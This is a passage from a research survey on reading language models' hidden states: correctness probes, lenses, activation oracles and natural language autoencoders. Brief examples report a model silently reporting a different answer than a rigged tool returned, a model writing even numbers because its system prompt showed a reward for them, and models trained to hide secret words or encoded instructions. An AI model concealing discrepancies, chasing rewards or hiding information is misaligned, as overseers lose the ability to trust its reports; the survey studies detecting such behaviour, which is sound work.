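
The final label is "wrong" in every row, including the first two, where the model would usually have succeeded. The continuation value falls most at line 2, which contains the first mistake. But at line 3 the model detects the problem and could still recover, so the point of no return is line 4.

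Whether a model will eventually answer correctly is a different question from whether it would answer correctly if interrupted now. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) treats these as separate prediction tasks. It also defines the continuation value relative to a fixed rule for sampling the rest of the chain, because the same prefix can have a different value under a different rule.

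A probe can learn to estimate continuation values from final labels alone. If 95% of chains that start like this one end correctly, a probe minimises its expected loss by giving such prefixes a score of 0.95. Subhnil and colleagues prove a general version of this result, provided that the hidden states retain everything in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome. They also prove that no probe can always identify the point of no return from the prefix alone if that point depends on what the model writes next. After line 2, for example, the model might write the check or go straight on to 145 ÷ 5.

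### Judging intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then recheck it or try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. (This is not the team behind *Reasoning as State Transition*.) They split chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a new attempt. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. The probe received the final-layer hidden state of the piece's last token, so it was predicting roughly whether the model would be right if it stopped there.

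They tested six reasoning models on GSM8K, two sets of competition mathematics (MATH and the harder AIME), and logic questions from KnowLogic. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The last figure contradicts the paper's statement that every probe exceeded 0.7. A linear probe was enough for many combinations of model and dataset.

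Zhang, Chen and colleagues also describe the probes as highly calibrated. A probe is calibrated if, among the answers it scores at about 80%, about 80% are correct. To measure this, they sorted the scores into bins and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert,$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are correct. The error was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three.

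A well-calibrated probe may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a probe that always outputs 0.7 has an expected calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probe's output and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and separation, and lower is better. We can estimate the share of correct answers in each test set from the probe's reported accuracy, precision and recall, then calculate the Brier score of always predicting that share. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe clearly beat this constant prediction on MATH (0.14 against about 0.21), but only slightly on KnowLogic (0.23 against 0.25). On AIME it did no better (0.11 against 0.10).

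Calibration also transferred less well than ranking. A probe trained on KnowLogic had an AUROC of 0.81 on AIME, about the same as a probe trained on AIME itself, but its calibration error was 0.31. Its scores put the answers in a useful order without being usable as probabilities. (In the appendix tables for the other five models, the results for probes trained and tested on the same dataset mostly repeat the Llama model's values, so the gains and losses listed there are unreliable.)

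The probe could also predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model wrote it. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and peaked at 79%. Roughly 70% of the intermediate answers in the main MATH test were correct, so always predicting "correct" would probably have beaten the early predictions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. On MATH, the Llama model normally got 88.6% of questions right. Stopping at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above 0.85 used about 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, a difference of about two questions. Raising the threshold to 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and used 19% fewer tokens. Stopping every chain after a fixed number of intermediate answers did worse. At a similar number of tokens, its accuracy was about 82.5%, compared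 with 87.4% for the probe.

The team concludes that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't use this information efficiently. The savings show that the probe is useful, but not that the model could have used the same signal, since the probe learned from answer keys. The team also did not test how well the text or the question alone could predict correctness. The first answer to an easy problem is probably right, so a probe that only detected easy problems would also save tokens.

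They also found that a probe on an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model did much worse, and suggest that training on long chains of thought improves self-verification. But that probe was trained on at most 1,000 examples, one per problem, while the reasoning model's probe was trained on 6,259.

Rescuing a failing chain seems harder than stopping a successful one. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states before and after the model generated a question about its unfinished solution, to predict the share of rollouts that would succeed. The probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one, although larger models also solve more problems, which makes their success easier to predict. When the predicted share was low, a second copy of the model generated an answer to the question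 and the first rewrote the step. These interventions were as likely to spoil correct chains as to rescue wrong ones. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes its error signal as diagnostic rather than causal.

### Three kinds of failure

What could help a failing chain depends on why it fails. Subhnil and colleagues divide incorrect chains into three types:

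- In a capability gap, $V_t^*$ is at most 0.1 from the start, so the model has almost no chance of solving the problem.
- In a near miss, $V_t^*$ never falls to 0.1, so another attempt from the last recorded step could still succeed.
- In between are chains that start out recoverable and become unrecoverable at some step. Subhnil and colleagues call these PITs, but "derailed" describes them well.

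They sampled 144,000 chains from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems. For every incorrect chain, they ran 8 rollouts each from the question, the first two steps and every second step after that, and 16 rollouts from some of these points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about 53% of the incorrect chains were capability gaps, 38% were derailed and 9% were near misses.

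Their main probe, the "confidence probe", is a small transformer that takes hidden states from two layers for each step so far. They trained it to predict the final label at every step. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A baseline using eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the team had set in advance for claiming that a probe used information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the baseline's AUROC by about 0.04.

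The confidence probe was also well calibrated, with errors of 0.014 and 0.024, but it missed most failures. Subhnil and colleagues counted an incorrect chain as missed if the probe's score at its end was at least 0.5:

| | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps missed | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed chains missed | 71% | 81% |
| Near misses missed | 49% | 47% |

A probe can be well calibrated and still miss many failures because only 17% of all chains at 8B were incorrect. If nothing in the hidden states distinguishes a failed chain from correct ones, a calibrated probe will score it well above 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct chains.

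The difference between derailed chains and near misses is more surprising, and problem difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Among chains whose best value at the start was above 0.75, the 8B probe still missed 82% of the derailed ones and 48% of the near misses. After the team controlled for this value, length, rated difficulty and the position of the answer, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained at 8B. At 4B, the gap was only 3.7 points, below their preset minimum of 8.

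### Two probes, opposite orders

A second probe on the same hidden states scored near misses above derailed chains, reversing the confidence probe's ranking. This "combined" probe had the same target of 1 for correct chains, but its target for incorrect chains was the share of successful rollouts at each step. The reversal casts some doubt on one possible explanation for the confidence probe's ranking, which is that a derailed chain might look more settled because the model has committed to its mistake.

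At 8B parameters, the confidence probe scored a randomly chosen derailed chain above a randomly chosen near miss with probability 0.76, and the combined probe did so with probability 0.40. At 4B, the probabilities were 0.67 and 0.36.

The rollout labels probably explain this. Suppose five of eight rollouts succeed from the last recorded step of a near miss, and none succeed from the last step of a derailed chain. The combined probe's targets are then 0.625 and 0, so its training rewards a higher score for the near miss. The confidence probe's target is 0 for both, so it can rank them by anything else that helps separate correct from incorrect chains.

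However, an ideal confidence probe would also give near misses the higher score, even though it learns only from final labels, because chains with a continuation value near 0.6 end correctly more often than chains with a value near 0. The observed ranking means that the confidence probe is far from this ideal when comparing failed chains, although it is well calibrated over all chains.

Subhnil and colleagues caution that the probes differ in more than their labels. The combined probe can use later steps when scoring an earlier one, weights steps differently, and was trained on a different schedule. The researchers didn't train a probe with the confidence probe's design on the combined probe's labels, which would have helped isolate the effect of the labels.

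Whatever caused the reversal, the hidden states support either ranking, so the result depends on how the researchers trained the probe as well as on what the model computed. Someone with only the first probe might conclude that derailed chains look correct "inside the model", and someone with only the second that they look worse than near misses.

One classifier did meet the preset margin. It distinguished capability gaps from derailed chains, two kinds of error that the confidence probe misses about equally often. Its input came from transcoders, networks that approximate part of a layer using a very large number of features, most of which are zero at any moment. At 8B, its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline without hidden states. That lead of 0.055 just exceeded the margin, but the lead at 4B was 0.049 and just missed it.

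The same method applied to ordinary hidden states scored 0.646 at 8B, below the baseline. The team suspects that part of the difference arises because the transcoder input had 40 times as many coordinates, but they didn't test a random expansion of the same size. The classifier also needs a finished chain that is already known to be wrong, so it can't be used during the first attempt, though it might help decide whether another is worthwhile.

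### Looking for the point of no return

Derailed chains usually fail late, with the typical point of no return 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A reasonable baseline is therefore to always pick the step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length, even though this uses neither the text nor the hidden states.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the point of no return in the 4B model's finished chains, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps. On 2,289 derailed chains from new problems, the probe was correct 46.3% of the time and the length rule 46.9%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to +1.4 percentage points, so the two were about equally good. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs, but the runs weren't independent, because they all used the same chains and differed only in random seed and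 one training weight.

Averaging five probes helped a little. With one setting of the training weight, the average beat the length rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0); with the other, the gain was 1.7 points and might be due to chance. At 8B, the team tested only a probe trained to estimate continuation values. It found the right place in 43% of cases, compared with 50% for the length rule.

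These results don't show that the hidden states lack the information, because an error in the extraction code often caused states to be recorded from earlier tokens than intended. For about half the chains, the state recorded for the final step belonged to an earlier step. The team didn't repeat the experiments with corrected positions.

The labels are also noisy. If a model has a 25% chance of success from some point, eight independent rollouts will all fail with probability $0.75^8$, or about 10%, and the point will look unrecoverable. Subhnil and colleagues consider this noise the more important limit. Better labels would require many more rollouts, which use the compute that a probe is meant to save.

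### Hard questions and failing attempts

When Subhnil and colleagues removed the effects of five variables, including rated difficulty and chain length, the confidence probe's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model. Any correctness probe could plausibly be detecting difficulty instead, because linear probes can detect difficulty before the model starts to reason. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the predictions of such probes had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

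*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. An agent, a language model that acts through software tools, attempted two tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every attempt at the first task a 0.1 risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 0.9 risk.

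There are 10 failures and 10 successes, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair it is the other way round. The remaining 18 pairs come from the same task and are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is

$$\frac{81 + 18 \times 0.5}{100} = 0.90,$$

although the predictor uses nothing from the attempt itself. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5.

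Real datasets contain far more tasks, so pairs from the same task have almost no influence on the overall score. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, they made up less than 0.07% of all pairs. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.945, but only 0.5 within tasks. Early in an attempt, existing monitors and hidden-state probes reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping attempts early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Predicting difficulty is still useful for deciding how much computation to give each task, but it can't identify which attempt at a task should stop.

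*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports the same issue for chains of thought. On public solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at a problem predicted a given attempt's outcome with an AUROC of 0.873. Near the start of the chain, a probe on a smaller R1 model did well when the test pooled different problems, but was at chance when the test compared attempts at the same problem (22 problems, 256 attempts each). Even a probe trained on states with each problem's average subtracted reached at most 0.556 when comparing attempts at the same problem.

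Most of the remaining signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of them, failed attempts were a quarter to a sixth as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the attempts can still differ in length, style or timing.

### Two answers to the same question

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) combined such comparisons with an early test. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. Kirin averaged the hidden states from three layers on all four passes and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

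The questions came from a synthetic logic task, in which each question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. An earlier version of the study used all the text before the final-answer line, but in 56% of the usable answers to one set of questions, that text already contained the correct conclusion. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded responses that stated an answer within those tokens.

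On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758. Surface features, which were only the model's average and lowest log-probability for the tokens it wrote, gave 0.515. The hidden states added 0.243, with a confidence interval from 0.129 to 0.365. The interval is wide because only 45 of the 412 test responses were wrong.

This baseline had almost no information about difficulty. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added features such as prompt length, the number of rules and the number of proof steps. The baseline then reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the interval for the gain (−0.006 to 0.109) included zero. The baseline also included which option was correct, because the probe could partly detect this from the hidden states. This made the test stricter, but the correct option would be unknown for a new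 question.

Kirin then compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question. The probe gave the correct response a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs from the second set (interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. Question difficulty can't explain this result, because both responses in a pair answer the same question. In the first set, the probe ranked 68% of 209 pairs correctly.

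The signal seems to depend on how soon the model answers. In a larger sample of 237 pairs from the second set, the incorrect response stated its answer first in 78% of cases. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. This suggests that it mostly detects when a model is heading towards an early, wrong answer, much like the short failures in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. The contrast is less certain than the overall 74%, because Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result and only 52 pairs fell outside the 78%.

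The visible text contains much of the same information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. It is also uncertain whether the within-question result holds for other tasks and models. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on another version of Ouro, and both intervals included the chance level of 50%.

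Kirin found that once the model had finished four responses to a question, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how many of the responses agreed. The early signal could still be useful for deciding whether to continue an attempt.

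## Translating hidden states into words

A correctness probe outputs a score, and an answer probe picks from options its designer chose in advance. Other methods output words, so they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. The simplest methods reuse the model's own output layer, while the most elaborate use language models trained to describe another model's hidden states.

Suppose a model has just processed "The capital of the country north of Spain is". To answer, it has to identify the country as France and then the capital as Paris. The word "France" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a reader that returns it from a middle layer may have detected the model's intermediate step. The reader could also have inferred "France" from the prompt, using geographic information learned in its own training.

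### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model gets its next-token probabilities by normalising the final hidden state and multiplying it by an output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with the state $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens requires no training, but using it assumes that every layer has the same coordinates as the final layer. This is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model but not in early layers, where the top-ranked words often make no sense.

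Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It adds an affine map for each layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's own next-token probabilities as closely as possible. (The Tele-Lens of Xu and colleagues also puts a trained map before the output matrix.) Training the map improves the readings from earlier layers, but it rewards the lens for predicting the output. If states that encode "the country north of Spain" usually lead to "Paris", the lens can return "Paris" before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step.

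### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose a different correction. They calculate how a small change to a state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final-layer state at that token and at each later one. If $h_{L,s}$ is the final-layer state at token $s$, the effect is a matrix of derivatives, which they average over pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{s \,\geq\, t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

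The Jacobian lens is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged. Because $J_\ell$ is an average that includes effects on later tokens, the Jacobian lens can return words that the model isn't about to write.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returned "spider" in the middle layers of Claude models. To test whether the model used this step, the team swapped "spider" for "ant" in the hidden states. Every word in the vocabulary has a lens vector, a direction in the hidden states that favours that word. If $V$ has the two words' vectors as its columns, and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, then $c = V^\dagger h$ gives the state's coordinates along them. The new state is

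$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. The rest of the state stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 prompts with one unspoken step, swaps like this moved the matching answer to the top in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer, and that the swaps don't work only because the vector for "ant" already contains some "6".

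The lens also tracked a short calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in Opus 4.5. Across successive layers, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42, then 49. Patching experiments showed that the same layers mattered. This is better evidence of intermediate steps than a plausible list of words would be.

However, these are short prompts that the model answers without writing anything down. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on the two-step prompts fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell much less when it wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. They suggest that written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, the lens may reveal less about a long chain of thought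 than about a calculation the model doesn't write out.

The lens also misses things. It has vectors only for single tokens. In the first third of the layers its readings are mostly noise, and in the last few layers it mostly returns the next word. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and they worked badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

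Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the model. A concept could therefore be present in the hidden states but missing from the readings. The choice of target also matters. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the standard lens failed on two models that reuse their layers, but a version aimed at a different state worked.

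The "global workspace" in Gurnee and colleagues' title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on this comparison, and the lens readings don't depend on it.

### Patchscopes and activation oracles

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. To translate a hidden state from one prompt, a researcher writes a second prompt, such as "The name of the country is", with a placeholder token in it. While the model processes the second prompt, the researcher replaces the placeholder's state with the state under study, and the model continues the text. If the same model processes both prompts, the method needs no training. But an entire language model now translates the state into words, so the output can also draw on what that model has learned about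 the world.

Also in 2024, Pan and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about inserted states, a task they call LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a copy of the target model, the model whose states it describes. It receives placeholder tokens and a question, and the researchers add a state $v_i$ from the target to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at each placeholder:

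$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This gives the inserted vector the same length as the state it joins, so the oracle receives its direction but not its original length.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and others were yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In most of the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the tokens whose hidden states it received.

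Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one set, each model had learned to give hints about a word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another set, the models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle's accuracy was 59%, against 52%. The paper's main tests don't measure whether an oracle can identify what a model has worked out partway through a chain of thought.

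### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

The question-and-answer training behind oracles requires researchers to know what the states should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbalizer turns a state $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor, $R$, tries to recover the state from the description alone. Training minimises

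$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average state and 1 if it recovers every state exactly. Training both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

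The team also used edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed a reward for even ones, and the model almost always wrote an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two states to the model's state. The model then wrote odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This suggests that the description captured something the model was using.

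However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the input text, and that further training barely changed the rate. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that the description has to narrow down the range of possible states instead of identifying a single one. They report that this limits the growth of such errors.

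A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scored descriptions by how well they matched a state. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. For the Spain prompt, "a geography question about a European capital" might be enough to distinguish the state from most others, whether the description then mentions France or Portugal.

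Reconstruction can also succeed when a description copies the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text scored 0.64. An autoencoder that received the states of 12 tokens scored about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Its results on other tests suggested that the copying did little harm, but a score of 0.64 is little evidence that a description reveals anything beyond the text.

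### What would make "France" informative

Here are some outputs that we might get for the state at "is" in the Spain prompt:

| Reader | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Logit lens, middle layer | unrelated word fragments |
| Tuned lens, middle layer | "Paris" |
| Jacobian lens, middle layer | "France", "capital" |
| Patchscopes | "France" |
| Activation oracle, asked which country the model has in mind | "France" |
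| Natural language autoencoder | "A question about a European capital, probably Paris" |

The lenses can't look up a country, but they might rank "France" highly because the state encodes "Spain" and the two words often occur together. We could test this by changing "north" to "west" in the prompt, which should replace "France" with "Portugal" if the state encodes the answer. Patchscopes, oracles and autoencoders would pass this test even if they recovered the prompt from the state and computed the answer themselves.

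A mistake by the target model would be more informative. If the target confuses north with west and answers "Lisbon", a reader that follows the target's reasoning should return "Portugal", while one that solves the problem itself would still return "France".

### Do verbalizers need the hidden states?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers reveal anything that isn't available from the text. They call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They used Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B.

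They first took six sets of questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Their baseline was the same language model without special training, given the input text and the question but no hidden states. On Llama, the baseline and the trained verbalizer both averaged 64% accuracy, while Patchscopes reached 38%. On Ministral, the baseline reached 68%, the verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes scored lowest even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them was right. The trained verbalizer beat the baseline on some sets, including athletes' sports on Llama (84% against 76%), but high scores on these questions don't require hidden states.

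Next, they tested whether a verbalizer could recover the input text from the hidden states. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its states, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy again averaged 64% over the six sets. Reconstructing the text would therefore be enough to explain the verbalizer's score, though this doesn't prove that the verbalizer does so internally. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates the two steps explicitly, using one model to convert the state to text and another to answer questions from that text alone.

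The most revealing tests involve facts that only one of the models knows. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained a target model on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names. In another, they shuffled the attributes, and in a third the attributes were themselves invented. The table shows the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama, calculated from the paper's results:

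| Who had learned the facts | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (names hint at the attributes) | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Target (attributes shuffled) | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Target (attributes invented) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer (attributes invented) | – | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only (attributes invented) | – | 37% | 27% |

When the names gave no hints, the trained verbalizer almost always failed. Given states from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones. Li and colleagues attribute most of Patchscopes' remaining 12% to lucky guesses, because there are few sports and board games to choose from and the method gets many attempts.

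The last row is the clearest evidence that a verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge, since the target had never learned these facts. Li and colleagues say a faithful verbalizer should score zero here. That is a little strict, because the last two rows probably both use at most ten options per attribute, so guessing among them would score at least 10%. But the scores are well above 10%, and about the same as when the target did know the facts. Although these were separate experiments, the comparison suggests that the target's knowledge contributed very little.

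A verbalizer can give a fluent, correct description without revealing what the target model has computed. It needs to recover only a name or topic from the hidden state, and can supply the other details from its own knowledge. If the two models share their training data, as a model and its copy do, their knowledge will usually agree, so ordinary questions won't show which model's knowledge the description came from.

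The zeros on invented attributes are harder to interpret. A verbalizer may struggle to write a made-up word it has never seen, even if the state encodes it. Or the target might retrieve a person's favourite food only when someone asks about it, so the state contains the name but not the food. A linear probe that Li and colleagues trained on the target's states for a version with fewer options averaged only 25%, about the same as the trained verbalizer.

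### Oracles on chains of thought

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Karvonen and colleagues' oracles on the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. In a sample of 77 queries on topics such as geometry and logic, a language model rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. When the oracle had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it, it kept returning the same numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

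Another test used problems in two versions, one complete and one with necessary information missing. The team found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the reasoning about either version. The tokens were therefore the same, but the hidden states differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information. However, unless a probe can distinguish the two versions from the same hidden states, those states may not have contained the information the oracle needed.

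The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon an approach. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points, remained after the team removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In 15 chains, the team changed the earlier mistake but not the tokens whose states the oracle received. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

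We would expect this if the oracle recovers nearby text, which researchers call text inversion. Most of its training examples reward that skill. The oracle may also answer without using the hidden states. On politically sensitive topics that Qwen avoids, it sometimes revealed more when the team left the states out. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every evaluation once without hidden states to measure this effect.

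The oracle did better on some tests. It detected that the team had slightly shifted the target's states towards a "pirate" concept before the shift was noticeable in the text. On 15 multiple-choice questions, it also chose the right reason for a change of direction 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model that had only the tokens, but this is a difference of about three questions.

Better training may help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds text written by the target to the training data and gives the oracle states from several layers and positions. Its conference abstract reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination. However, an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds this in its own tests and cites earlier work in which language models' written confidence barely predicted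 whether their answers were correct.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the state lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a state contains from what an oracle can put into words. In the accompanying post, after extra training, some oracles could no longer name a particular concept. The original oracle could still name it, and a linear probe could find it inside the failing oracles, which usually gave their wrong answers confidently.

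### Facts that only the target knows

Defenders of verbalizers can reply that Li and colleagues tested only two methods on small models, and that better training can produce verbalizers that convey the target's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues argued this in response to an earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper. They rebuilt the test with shuffled attributes and used oracles trained only on the original model, before it learned about the invented people. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

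The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle's training didn't include the facts. But some of the improvement may have come from more plausible guesses. Running the same oracle on states from the original model, which doesn't know the facts either, would show how accurate guessing alone can be.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It used four base models, each with three copies trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers were trained only on the base models' states, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. They also returned different words for the three copies when the text was identical. Since the text and the verbalizer's own knowledge were the same each time, neither text inversion nor that knowledge can explain the different words.

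Tests of whether a model's secret word can be read from its hidden states need to count false alarms. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one model's verbalizations mentioned "book" in 40% of cases where the secret was a different word, so a high success rate for "book" was weak evidence that the method had detected the secret. Naming a secret word trained into a model is also probably easier than reading a temporary result, such as a running total in a calculation.

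Li and colleagues suggest finding inputs that the target and the verbalizer answer differently, then checking whether the target's hidden states change the verbalizer's answer. To test reasoning in this way, we could train one copy of a model to treat "Maro" as a code name for France, and another to treat it as a code name for Italy. We would then give both copies the prompt "The capital of Maro is". The verbalizer would have information about both countries but not about the code name. If it returned "France" for the first copy and "Italy" for the second, the difference would have to come from the hidden states.

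The researchers would first have to confirm that the copies answer "Paris" and "Rome", and that a probe can find the country in the hidden states. They would also need to use a layer where "Paris" and "Rome" aren't yet decodable. Otherwise, the verbalizer could decode the capital and infer the country from it.

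## Testing whether the probe has learned the task by itself

A verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge instead of the hidden states. A probe starts without knowledge, but it can learn the task from its labelled examples. A large probe trained on enough library problems might itself compute 27 from the numbers in the question before the model has started the calculation.

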